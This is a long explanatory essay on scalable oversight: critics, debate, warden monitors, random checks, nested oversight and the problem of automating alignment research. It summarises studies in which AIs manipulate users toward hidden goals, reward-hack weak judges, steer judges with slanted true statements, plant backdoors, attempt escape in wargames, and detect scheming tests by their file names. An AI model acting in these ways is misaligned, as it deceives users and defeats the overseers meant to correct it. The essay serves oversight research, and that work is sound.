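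Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches and failed. Once they had Claude's algorithm, they could understand, simplify and strengthen it, and apply it to further problems. Nine days later, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave a simpler argument for a slightly weaker result.

The algebra at the centre of the simplified proof needs only school mathematics to check. Take any numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, *b*₁, *b*₂, *b*₃, *u*₁, *u*₂, *v*₁ and *v*₂, and set *u*₃ = 0 and *v*₃ = −*v*₁ − *v*₂. Then

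$$u_1v_1+u_2v_2=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big[(a_1+u_j)(b_j+v_j)+b_j(a_2-u_j)\big]-(b_1+b_2+b_3)(a_1+a_2)$$

We can check this by multiplying out each bracket, which gives (*a*₁ + *a*₂)*b*ⱼ + *a*₁*v*ⱼ + *u*ⱼ*v*ⱼ. When we add the three brackets, the first terms cancel against the product that the formula subtracts. The second terms add up to zero because the three *v*s do. Only *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ is left.

The right side uses seven multiplications to get something that normally takes two, but the algorithm has to calculate many entries of a large table, and it can reuse six of the seven for other entries. The identity goes back to the mathematician Arnold Schönhage in 1981. Claude found a way to use it when only some of the entries are needed. Experts had already given up on the search that led to this method, but an expert can confirm the method one step at a time.

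These people were unusually well placed to follow the proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams already knew the relevant techniques and why earlier attempts had failed, and a programmer who only uses such algorithms would have had a much harder time. Claude also helped by checking the main results in Lean, and Karingula and Lovett used AI agents to look for simplifications. Other AI proofs are harder to follow, such as the 17.4 million lines for the Riemann hypothesis. The results that experts can absorb within days are also the ones that quickly get a readable write-up, so they may make AI proofs look easier to follow than they are overall.

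The physics problems, however, support the same conclusion as 3SUM. The specialists had made mistakes that Astra hadn't, but they could find those mistakes once the disagreement showed them where to look. In a calculation or a proof, each step is either valid or not, and a weaker solver can often tell which. A diagnosis from a list of symptoms is harder to check, because a doctor may agree with everything the AI says about each symptom and still not know whether it has weighed them correctly.

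### Which tasks stay within the rule

Some checks stay equally easy however capable the AI becomes. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8051, no matter who or what found the factors. The same goes for finding a quotation on the cited page, running a repaired program on the file that used to crash it, and having Lean check a proof of a statement that the user can read. Better AI can also make more tasks checkable in this way by supplying certificates that used to take too much work to produce, such as proofs that a program has a certain security property.

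Tasks also stay within the rule when the user sets the standard. A person who asks for a wedding toast can tell whether it sounds like something they would want to say, even if the model is a better writer. For a while, people may also continue to choose which research questions to pursue. Chandra and colleagues found that agents asked for new physics problems tended to dwell on details a physicist might find uninteresting, though they describe this as their experience, not a measurement.

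The rule stops covering tasks where the user relies on their own good judgment of the subject to recognize a correct answer, such as diagnosing a patient from a written history, reviewing code by reading it, or deciding whether a legal analysis has overlooked something. When a person and an AI answer independently and only one of them is wrong, the one who errs more often is more likely to be wrong. Once the person errs more often, the fact that they would have answered differently is no longer a good reason to reject the AI's answer.

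Different users reach that point at different times. A specialist in black-hole physics may still be able to check an answer in their field after a day of work. A physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer, and most physicists could check only a fraction of the 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval*. Under the recognition rule, they should not give the rest to Astra, which solved 98% of the collection at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The rule therefore forbids more delegation as AI systems become less likely to be wrong. It still protects these physicists from errors they couldn't detect, but it also makes them give up many correct answers.

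Many jobs include some tasks where a person can still check a more capable AI and others where they can't. A lawyer can confirm that each clause an AI quotes from a contract is really there, long after the AI has become better at noticing which clause is missing. A doctor who can no longer judge an AI's diagnosis can still order the blood test that would confirm it, and the test is just as informative when the AI is better at diagnosis.

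## Can AI assistance let weaker judges oversee stronger systems?

A blood test can settle a diagnosis that the doctor can't judge, but many answers have no such test. Another AI could help judge these. Such methods, called scalable oversight, are meant to let overseers judge systems that are better than them at a task, usually by replacing a question the overseer can't answer with an easier one.

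Suppose a woman wants to know whether an AI's treatment plan for her hospitalized father is sound. An AI critic might object that one dose is too high for his kidneys, and she would only have to decide whether that objection is right. Two AIs might argue for rival plans, and she would have to decide which made the better case. Or an AI might break the plan into small claims, such as that two of the drugs don't interact. She could look these up, but she would also have to judge whether the claims cover everything that matters.

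Such methods are hard to test, because if nobody can judge the AI's answers, nobody can check the overseer's verdicts either. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way around this problem called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Clinicians take part only at the end, when they score the result.

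In a first trial, Bowman and colleagues had non-experts answer difficult exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story they could look at for only five minutes. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The researchers used existing answer keys instead of experts to judge the answers. The results cover only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who had done better unaided than the assistant alone.

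Sandwiching can't test oversight of models that are more capable than experts, which is the case that matters most for the future. The experts have to mark the results, so the model must be worse than they are, and the capability gap in these tests is at most the gap between a layperson and a specialist.

### An AI that looks for flaws

AI critics can help because confirming a flaw is usually easier than ruling flaws out. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. It raises 65 objections, of which 16 are justified. A person who could tell good objections from bad ones would remove 16 of the 20 errors after looking at 65 answers instead of 1,000. The other four errors would remain because the critic didn't object to them.

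In earlier experiments, AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and in AI-written code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticize. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and defended its answer. A second copy of that model could object, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the answer was correct.

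The experiments covered five pairings of stronger and weaker models. In three, adding the critic raised the judge's catch rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left its false-alarm rate roughly unchanged. In the other two, it made no difference. The critics in those pairings were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked the answer much less often after seeing a critique. They summarized the objection instead of testing it. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement.

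Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and every judge was a model. But people could easily make the same mistake as the two weakest judges, since a second opinion seems like a reason to check less. A critic helps the patient's daughter only if she looks up the dose it flags.

### An adviser that watches the conversation

A critic can also comment on how an AI treats the user. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 120 people, who each made four decisions while talking to an AI. In two of the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering them to an investment fund with a high broker fee. For some participants, a second, weaker AI (the "warden") monitored the conversations and privately warned them of possible manipulation, but it couldn't block anything.

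In manipulative conversations without the warden, people chose the option the AI was steering them toward in 65.4% of decisions, although some may have chosen it anyway. With the warden, they did so in 30.4%. The reduction was significant in three of the four scenarios, but not when people were choosing between job candidates, where the warden was less effective at warning them.

The warden also made people warier of honest assistants, whose success rate in guiding them to a suitable decision fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the investment scenario, it sometimes flagged an honest assistant's interest in the best average return as possible manipulation. Suppose a bad decision does equal harm in either kind of conversation. A warden that prevents 35 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and causes 8.6 per 100 honest ones then does more good than harm only if more than about 20%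 of conversations are manipulative. Few people would keep using an assistant that tried to manipulate them that often. A warden makes more sense where manipulation would do much more damage than excessive caution, as when an AI asks for access to all of a user's files.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations with models in place of users. The manipulative AI succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. This is encouraging, because the weaker warden worked almost as well as the stronger one. But no single model predicted people's behavior well, and the strongest manipulators were ordinary commercial models from early 2026. A far more capable model might learn to persuade people in ways that a weaker warden doesn't notice.

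The people in the study also had the information they needed to choose well, such as the candidates' profiles or the funds' payoffs. The warden helped them use their own judgment, so it would be less useful to someone who couldn't judge the options. They also had to recognize which warnings to ignore.

### Debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so that the best way to win is to tell the truth. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

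*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, including members of New York University's debate team, as stand-ins for capable future AI. The debaters argued over questions about science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read, and could reveal short quotations that the system certified as genuine. Under consultancy, where a single debater argues for one answer, 52% of judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Under debate, 46% came from the honest debater missing an argument or a piece of evidence. More skilled debaters should therefore make judges more accurate under debate but less accurate under consultancy.

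The judges did no better under debate than under consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. A few months later, however, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for debate with AI debaters on the same kind of stories. It also confirmed the prediction about skill with model judges, which became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive and less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

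Two later experiments used claims about the real world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) chose scientific and technical subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. About half of its judges started with a false belief about the subject.

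| Experiment | Judges | Correct without AI | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 61% before consultancy, 63% before debate | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51% before consultancy, 41% before debate | 49% | 58% |

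Debate came out ahead in every row, but the results at the top depend on the judges of the story questions lacking a document rather than ability. A debater who could quote the decisive sentence gave them something close to a certificate, which they only had to understand. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that model judges did better with debate than by answering directly when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. The results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. A person facing a much stronger system may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the argument.

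The lower rows are closer to that situation, and the gains there are smaller. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the final score is consistent with 53 correct verdicts out of 92, which isn't clearly better than guessing but is a significant improvement on those judges' starting score. More confident judges tended to be more accurate. Among people who had read a debate and rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but only 28% of the judges were that confident. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, gave 65% accuracy. Letting them discuss the debate with each other did not help.

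Consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate because the consultant is wrong half the time, whereas a good AI is usually right. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, only 49% of judges who started with the right answer kept it after a consultant argued against it. Someone deciding whether to add debate to a good AI needs to compare the AI's answers with and without debate. Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time and a judge who hears a debate picks the right side 88% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. Among 1,000 answers, the judge rejects about 18 of the 20 wrong ones and 118 of the 980 correct ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 2% to about 0.3%, but 87% of the rejected answers are correct. Debate with this judge would be worth using where rejecting a correct answer does little harm, but it would be a poor way to decide when to overrule the AI.

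### Replacing the human judge

A developer can't ask people to judge millions of debates, so most plans for training AI this way use a model as the judge. The evidence for using model judges is mixed. In the 2026 experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. A small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models had probably already learned many of the answers, so they had less to gain than people did. Carro and colleagues also didn't have domain experts verify the statements, so some of the answers they counted as correct may be debatable.

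*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives a more favourable result. A model learned to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its answers. Without a critic, the model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking), and its real performance got worse. When a critic argued against its answers, the judge stayed accurate for many more training steps. However, the critic can also learn to exploit the judge unless developers limit what the critic can do.

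The researchers could detect the exploitation because the mathematics problems had known answers. Without those answers, a rising score from the judge would look like progress. Human evaluators were misled in this way when models learned to argue better for wrong answers and won more of their approval. Someone using a system trained this way has to tell whether the judge was reliable, usually without having seen any of the debates.

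### Steering a judge with true statements

A judge can also reach the right verdict and still form a false impression. Suppose two AIs debate whether a bridge design is safe, and it is. The winning debater could choose, from dozens of true arguments, the ones that make a particular steel supplier look good, and its opponent would have no false claim to expose.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a mathematical version of this problem. One AI reports a series of probabilities, and the other can challenge any of them. The judge then estimates the disputed figure and rules against the first AI only if its report is off by more than a fixed tolerance. If the tolerance is one percentage point, the AI can report 70.5% when the truth is 70%, and it can make a similar deviation in every round without losing a challenge. Together, these deviations can convey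 information about a matter the judge wasn't asked to decide, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

In the proposed remedy, the opponent looks for deviations that persist across several rounds, which gives the judge more work. The remedy reduces opportunities for this kind of steering but does not eliminate them.

The judge in this analysis is an algorithm, and the mathematics measures how much information the transcript contains, not whether it would influence anyone. Still, the general point applies at least as much to people. A more capable AI will presumably have more true arguments to choose from. The judge would have to recognize a slant in the selection, which requires knowing something about the arguments neither side made.

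### Many small checks

People have found it hard to judge a task by breaking it into parts, even though this seems like the safest method because nobody should have to judge anything difficult. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2020, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

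*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out how reliable the steps would have to be. Its model comes from interactive proofs, a part of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a prover with unlimited computing power. In the paper's example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, for example that no speaker has two overlapping sessions. In each round, the organizer picks one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

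Suppose the organizer draws the requirement about a speaker called Lee. The AI points to a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. However persuasive the AI is, it can't change the times in the records, so the organizer sees that they overlap and rejects the schedule.

If the check passes, the organizer draws again. Let *J* be the number of requirements, and suppose a faulty schedule breaks only one of them. A random draw finds the fault with probability 1/*J*. If the organizer carries out each check correctly with a probability of at least *h*, the chance that the faulty schedule passes *n* checks is at most

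$$\left(1-\frac{h}{J}\right)^{n}$$

The organizer accepts the schedule once this number falls below a limit chosen in advance. The other bound concerns a schedule without faults. If an honest AI supplies the right entries with a probability of at least *s* each time, a good schedule passes *n* checks with a probability of at least

$$(sh)^{n}$$

More checks therefore protect the organizer from bad schedules but give a good one more chances to fail. With 10 requirements, *h* = 98%, *s* = 99% and a limit of 5%, the organizer needs 30 checks, and under the second bound a good schedule is guaranteed only a 40% chance of passing. Checking each requirement once would be better, because a single fault would slip through at most 2% of the time and a good schedule would pass at least 74% of the time.

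Random checks are more useful when each one is likely to expose any error. To check a claimed product of two large tables of numbers (matrices), a person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, which takes far less arithmetic than redoing the product. Each check exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five checks with redoing the multiplication once, for the same total effort. The five checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, against 6.2% for the full calculation, because a person is more likely to make a mistake in a long calculation. They accept a correct product at least 91% of the time, against 94% for the full calculation.

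These percentages assume certain rates of human error, and the simulations that accompany the theory involved no people. If the long calculation were slightly easier, it would keep its advantage in accepting correct products, and its rate of accepting wrong ones would also be low enough.

The limit on accepting false claims doesn't weaken as the AI improves, as long as nothing the AI says makes the person less reliable. Of the methods here, this one has the best claim to work for people overseeing much stronger systems. But it needs a claim that is definitely true or false, and checks with a known chance of exposing an error. There is no complete list of the ways a treatment plan could be wrong, and the same is true of many research questions on which experts disagree. The organizer also has to recognize whether the list of requirements is complete. If the list omits room capacity, the schedule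 can pass every check and still put 300 people in a room for 50.

### As the capability gap grows

Most of these experiments test one gap between judge and AI at a time. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how success changes with the size of the gap, using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the stronger player's rating is *g* points higher, the weaker one wins with probability

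$$\frac{1}{1+10^{g/400}}$$

A player rated 400 Elo points below its opponent has about a 9% chance of winning. But a model's skill at an oversight task may rise faster or more slowly than its general ability, so Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths play four games against each other. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an AI rated 400 points higher in general ability.

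| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's large lead is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. More encouragingly, better models made better judges, while better debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, improvement helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better.

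All the players were models from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers had told them to deceive. The backdoors were often obvious to humans. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how well a person would oversee a much stronger AI. However, oversight generally succeeded less often as the capability gap widened, and there is no obvious reason why people would be an exception.

The estimates already assume the best use of a technique called nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, and four steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 66% of the time. People would directly judge only the weakest model in the chain. Besides recognizing whether its answers are correct, they would need to know that it will judge the next model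 honestly and well on questions where they can't check its verdict.

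## Can people delegate AI safety research under this rule?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, including whether one AI will reliably oversee another. AI companies hope to delegate much of this research to AI as well. The recognition rule allows this only if their researchers could tell a sound method for making the next AI safe from one that merely looks sound. If they can't, they may not discover that a method is flawed until the next AI is already in use.

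Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, proposed a plan of this kind in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). People would build an AI just good enough to do alignment research, then spend their time judging its work instead of trying to solve the whole problem themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the main reason for trying this in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). If AI greatly speeds up the development of more capable AI, human safety researchers may be too slow and too few to keep up.

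AI already does much of the work at the leading companies. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development as of August 2026. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The person can do all of this without understanding the result.

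### The ignorant client

John Wentworth, who disputed the slogan that verification is easier than generation, applied his doubts to this plan in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He describes a comedy video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI to solve alignment would, like the client, not know what they need, what to ask or which requests make sense.

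In Wentworth's main example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them and decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that a prediction about text is not evidence of how the action will turn out. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

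These people can't correct their mistakes because they don't know that anything has gone wrong. Hiring a better expert doesn't help either, because it takes some expertise to tell an expert from a confident charlatan. With AI, the equivalent problem is knowing which behaviour to reward in training. Wentworth thinks better interfaces could prevent some errors, but their designers would need to know which errors to expect. He therefore says anyone who hopes to outsource alignment should get better at it themselves. Partial knowledge still helps, since a boss who had thought about dangers other than deception would be more likely to spot the mistake.

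A later review of the essay objected that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were false for alignment, even a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. Leike makes the same argument, and a commenter on a related discussion added that people who can't recognize a good idea would fail without AI too. These arguments are a good reason not to treat human research as the safe alternative, but they don't show that AI research is as easy to judge as human research. Researchers can usually assume that a respected colleague who proposes a method was trying to find one that works, but they have less reason to assume this about an AI trained to win their approval.

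### Plans that nobody could check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that people couldn't check the outputs that matter most. He is concerned with "pivotal" acts, which are drastic enough to keep the world safe from dangerous AI. If people can't already carry out such an act, an AI that finds a way must be using facts they don't know, so they can't work out everything its plan would do. An AI whose plans people fully understood in advance would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and that could safely save the world once people had checked it.

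He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they haven't discovered.

The argument is weaker for research than for plans of action. People can often confirm a fact once they're given it, even if they didn't know it before, as the experts did with Claude's faster algorithm for 3SUM. A thirteenth-century reader could have built the air conditioner and felt the cool air. Yudkowsky makes an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Carlsmith quotes him saying that people can see its results and verify that they are good. But the argument still has force where people would have to approve a plan before seeing any of its effects, because nobody can safely test a plan by carrying it out if a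 mistake would be catastrophic.

Paul Christiano answered in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. He also rejects the idea that safety depends on a single pivotal act. AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as by advancing alignment research or showing convincingly that another system is unsafe, and people could judge each contribution separately.

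Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without argument, and he partly acknowledges that his appeal to experience has a limit. Engineers usually solve problems by trying things and fixing what fails. But Christiano expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to solve it in time. He thinks people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions, though he still expects them to learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore differ mainly on how much those experiments reveal about stronger systems.

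### How good the evaluators would have to be

Leike supports the plan with evidence from peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. When the conference gave the same papers to two committees, the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers were right, since they can share a mistaken idea of what good work looks like. Still, their decisions clearly depended on something in the papers, and reviewing took about a hundredth of the effort of writing them.

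Leike adds that work designed to mislead may be much harder to judge. For example, a malicious AI could plant a hidden behaviour in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would find nothing wrong with the code. He also notes that if a program is too dangerous to run before it is reviewed, writing a new one might be easier than finding the flaw. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike hoped to start with research whose flaws people could confirm once an AI critic pointed them out, but he didn't know a reliable way to identify such tasks.

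When other researchers questioned the plan in 2022, Leike replied that the main danger is accepting a bad proposal. Rejecting a good one does little harm, because the AI can produce more with additional computing power. The evaluator therefore has to catch nearly all bad proposals but can wrongly reject many good ones. Leike thought people without AI assistance were unlikely to meet even this relaxed standard, though he didn't rule it out when they were evaluating the first AI systems able to do useful alignment research. He was more optimistic about people working with AI assistants.

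The relaxed standard is still very demanding if sound proposals are rare. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound. An evaluator who rejects 99% of the flawed ones and 80% of the sound ones will accept about ten flawed proposals and two sound ones. Using more computing power to generate another 1,000 proposals would add about two more sound ones, but also ten more flawed ones, so the proportion of accepted proposals that are sound would not improve. For 99% of the accepted proposals to be sound, the evaluator would have to reject about 99.998% of the flawed ones. If half of the AI's proposals were sound, rejecting about 99.8% would be enough.

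Wentworth objected that an AI rewarded for proposals that look good to reviewers is also rewarded for proposals that fool them. Christiano thought the size of this problem depends on the field. Recognizing a good answer is far easier than finding one in mathematics, but it may not be much easier in fields that rest on complicated judgments. He placed alignment somewhere in between.

### Experiments and arguments

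Carlsmith's division makes that middle position more precise, because some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. The easiest work to judge aims to raise a single score, such as how accurately a model predicts text. The next easiest is what he calls normal science, in which researchers run experiments, interpret them and test the predictions that follow. He thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating this kind of work, and that it includes much alignment research, such as measuring how often a model cheats on its tasks or examining its internal workings. In a talk at Anthropic, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025), he noted that alignment researchers can repeat experiments quickly and can read or change any part of the model they are studying, both of which are harder in biology.

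The hardest work to judge is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements often persist for generations. His definition depends on how people can test the work, not on how abstract it is. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because astronomers could check its predictions. The first proposals for AI debate did count, since nobody could test them yet. Carlsmith also cites Yudkowsky's complaint that people had spent ten years trying to decide whether to believe him or Christiano about alignment. Yudkowsky considered both men honest, but an AI might not be.

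One commenter objected that normal science also depends on conceptual insight. He had found two figures, about one millisecond and about ten, for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. He thought one experiment had measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between cells rather than how quickly it was reabsorbed. Carlsmith replied that if an AI suggested this explanation, scientists could probably test it. The commenter answered that he still couldn't verify an AI's assurance that a paper had no such conceptual gap. Carlsmith's division therefore shows which claims people can test, but someone still has to think of the right test.

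Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first, then using it to improve the tools for judging conceptual research. For example, AIs could run thousands of experiments on oversight methods, including ones people haven't thought of. He thinks this might produce an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers without relying on any major conceptual advance that people can't test.

But Carlsmith accepts that one conceptual task remains even then. A company that wants to rely on a new AI needs a safety case, an argument that the system is safe enough to use. To make that argument, someone has to combine many experimental results into a judgment about a situation that no experiment has covered. He points out that engineers do this for rockets and nuclear plants, so it isn't hopeless. But those engineers understand their machines far better than anyone understands a large AI model.

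### When correct findings add up to a wrong conclusion

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, focus mainly on that last step in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that even if the AIs doing the research have no hidden goals and never sabotage their work, a company could still end up with a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

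Bowkis and colleagues focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a small, harmless model implies about a powerful one. If developers use human ratings to train an AI on such tasks, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people overlook. An AI may also make mistakes no human would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that tests whether a model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal, and saves the test in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the file name and behave well.

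Science normally corrects such errors eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone had a chance to correct the mistake.

Breaking the assessment into smaller questions doesn't remove the need for judgment. One question might be how relevant an experiment is to whether the next AI is scheming, and experts may disagree about that too. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking up the assessment still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this is true of alignment research.

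Even if people judged every part correctly, they could combine the parts wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks very low. But if they all assume the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do, and that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails.

A smaller example shows how much this matters. Suppose that before any tests, there is a 20% chance that the next AI is scheming. Four research teams each run a different test. An AI that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming one passes any single test 20% of the time. The AI passes all four. If the tests are independent, a scheming AI would do this with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, and the chance that this AI is scheming falls to

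$$\frac{0.2\times 0.0016}{0.2\times 0.0016+0.8}\approx 0.04\%$$

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all four tests rest on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming AI passes every one. Otherwise it passes each test independently with a probability of one in nine. Each test on its own is exactly as reliable as before, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. But a scheming AI now passes all four about 10% of the time, and the chance that this one is scheming is

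$$\frac{0.2\times 0.1001}{0.2\times 0.1001+0.8}\approx 2.4\%$$

That is about 61 times the first estimate. Adding more tests with the same possible flaw hardly helps.

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming if they may share a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 21 |
| 2 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 37 |
| 4 | 1 in 2,501 | 1 in 41 |
| 10 | 1 in 39 million | 1 in 41 |

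A reviewer could read all ten reports, confirm that each one states its test's reliability correctly, and still believe the figure of 1 in 39 million, which wrongly treats the tests as independent. To avoid this mistake, the reviewer needs to judge roughly how likely a shared flaw is, and experts may disagree about that. The problem is likely to be worse with AI researchers, because copies of one model have the same training and may make the same assumptions. Human researchers also share assumptions, but they come from different universities and have rivals who want to prove them wrong.

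Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing engineering methods that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. An AI could also select a few key papers for people to study, although they would have to trust its selection. The paper makes an argument and doesn't measure how strongly the errors of AI researchers are correlated. It suggests experiments, such as having AI predict groups of related events to test whether it can combine correlated evidence correctly.

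### Examining the researchers

There may be too much AI research for experts to read long before it becomes too difficult for them to understand. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described "days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". They also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while reviewers were writing fewer comments per line. They propose a comprehension audit, which would test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research understand it.

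Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change in how a company trains its models. After studying it, they would question the people responsible at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, like a thesis defence. Those people would have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display parts of the work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

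| What the auditors ask about | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| Overall design, how the software behaves, and the decisions made along the way | Thorough |
| Main findings and the analysis of results | Good familiarity |
| Why the AI model itself behaves as it does | No more than is usual in the industry |

Each important point would need someone on the team who could answer questions about it, but no one would have to know everything. The auditors would look for evidence that these people understood the work when the team approved it, so studying it just before the meeting shouldn't count. The team would receive a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team had fixed the problem. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

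A modest number of audits could reveal whether many people don't understand the projects they are responsible for. If this is true of a quarter of all projects, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. If it is true of only 5%, a 99% chance requires 90 audits, so auditors would also need to look for warning signs, such as code that nobody appears to have reviewed.

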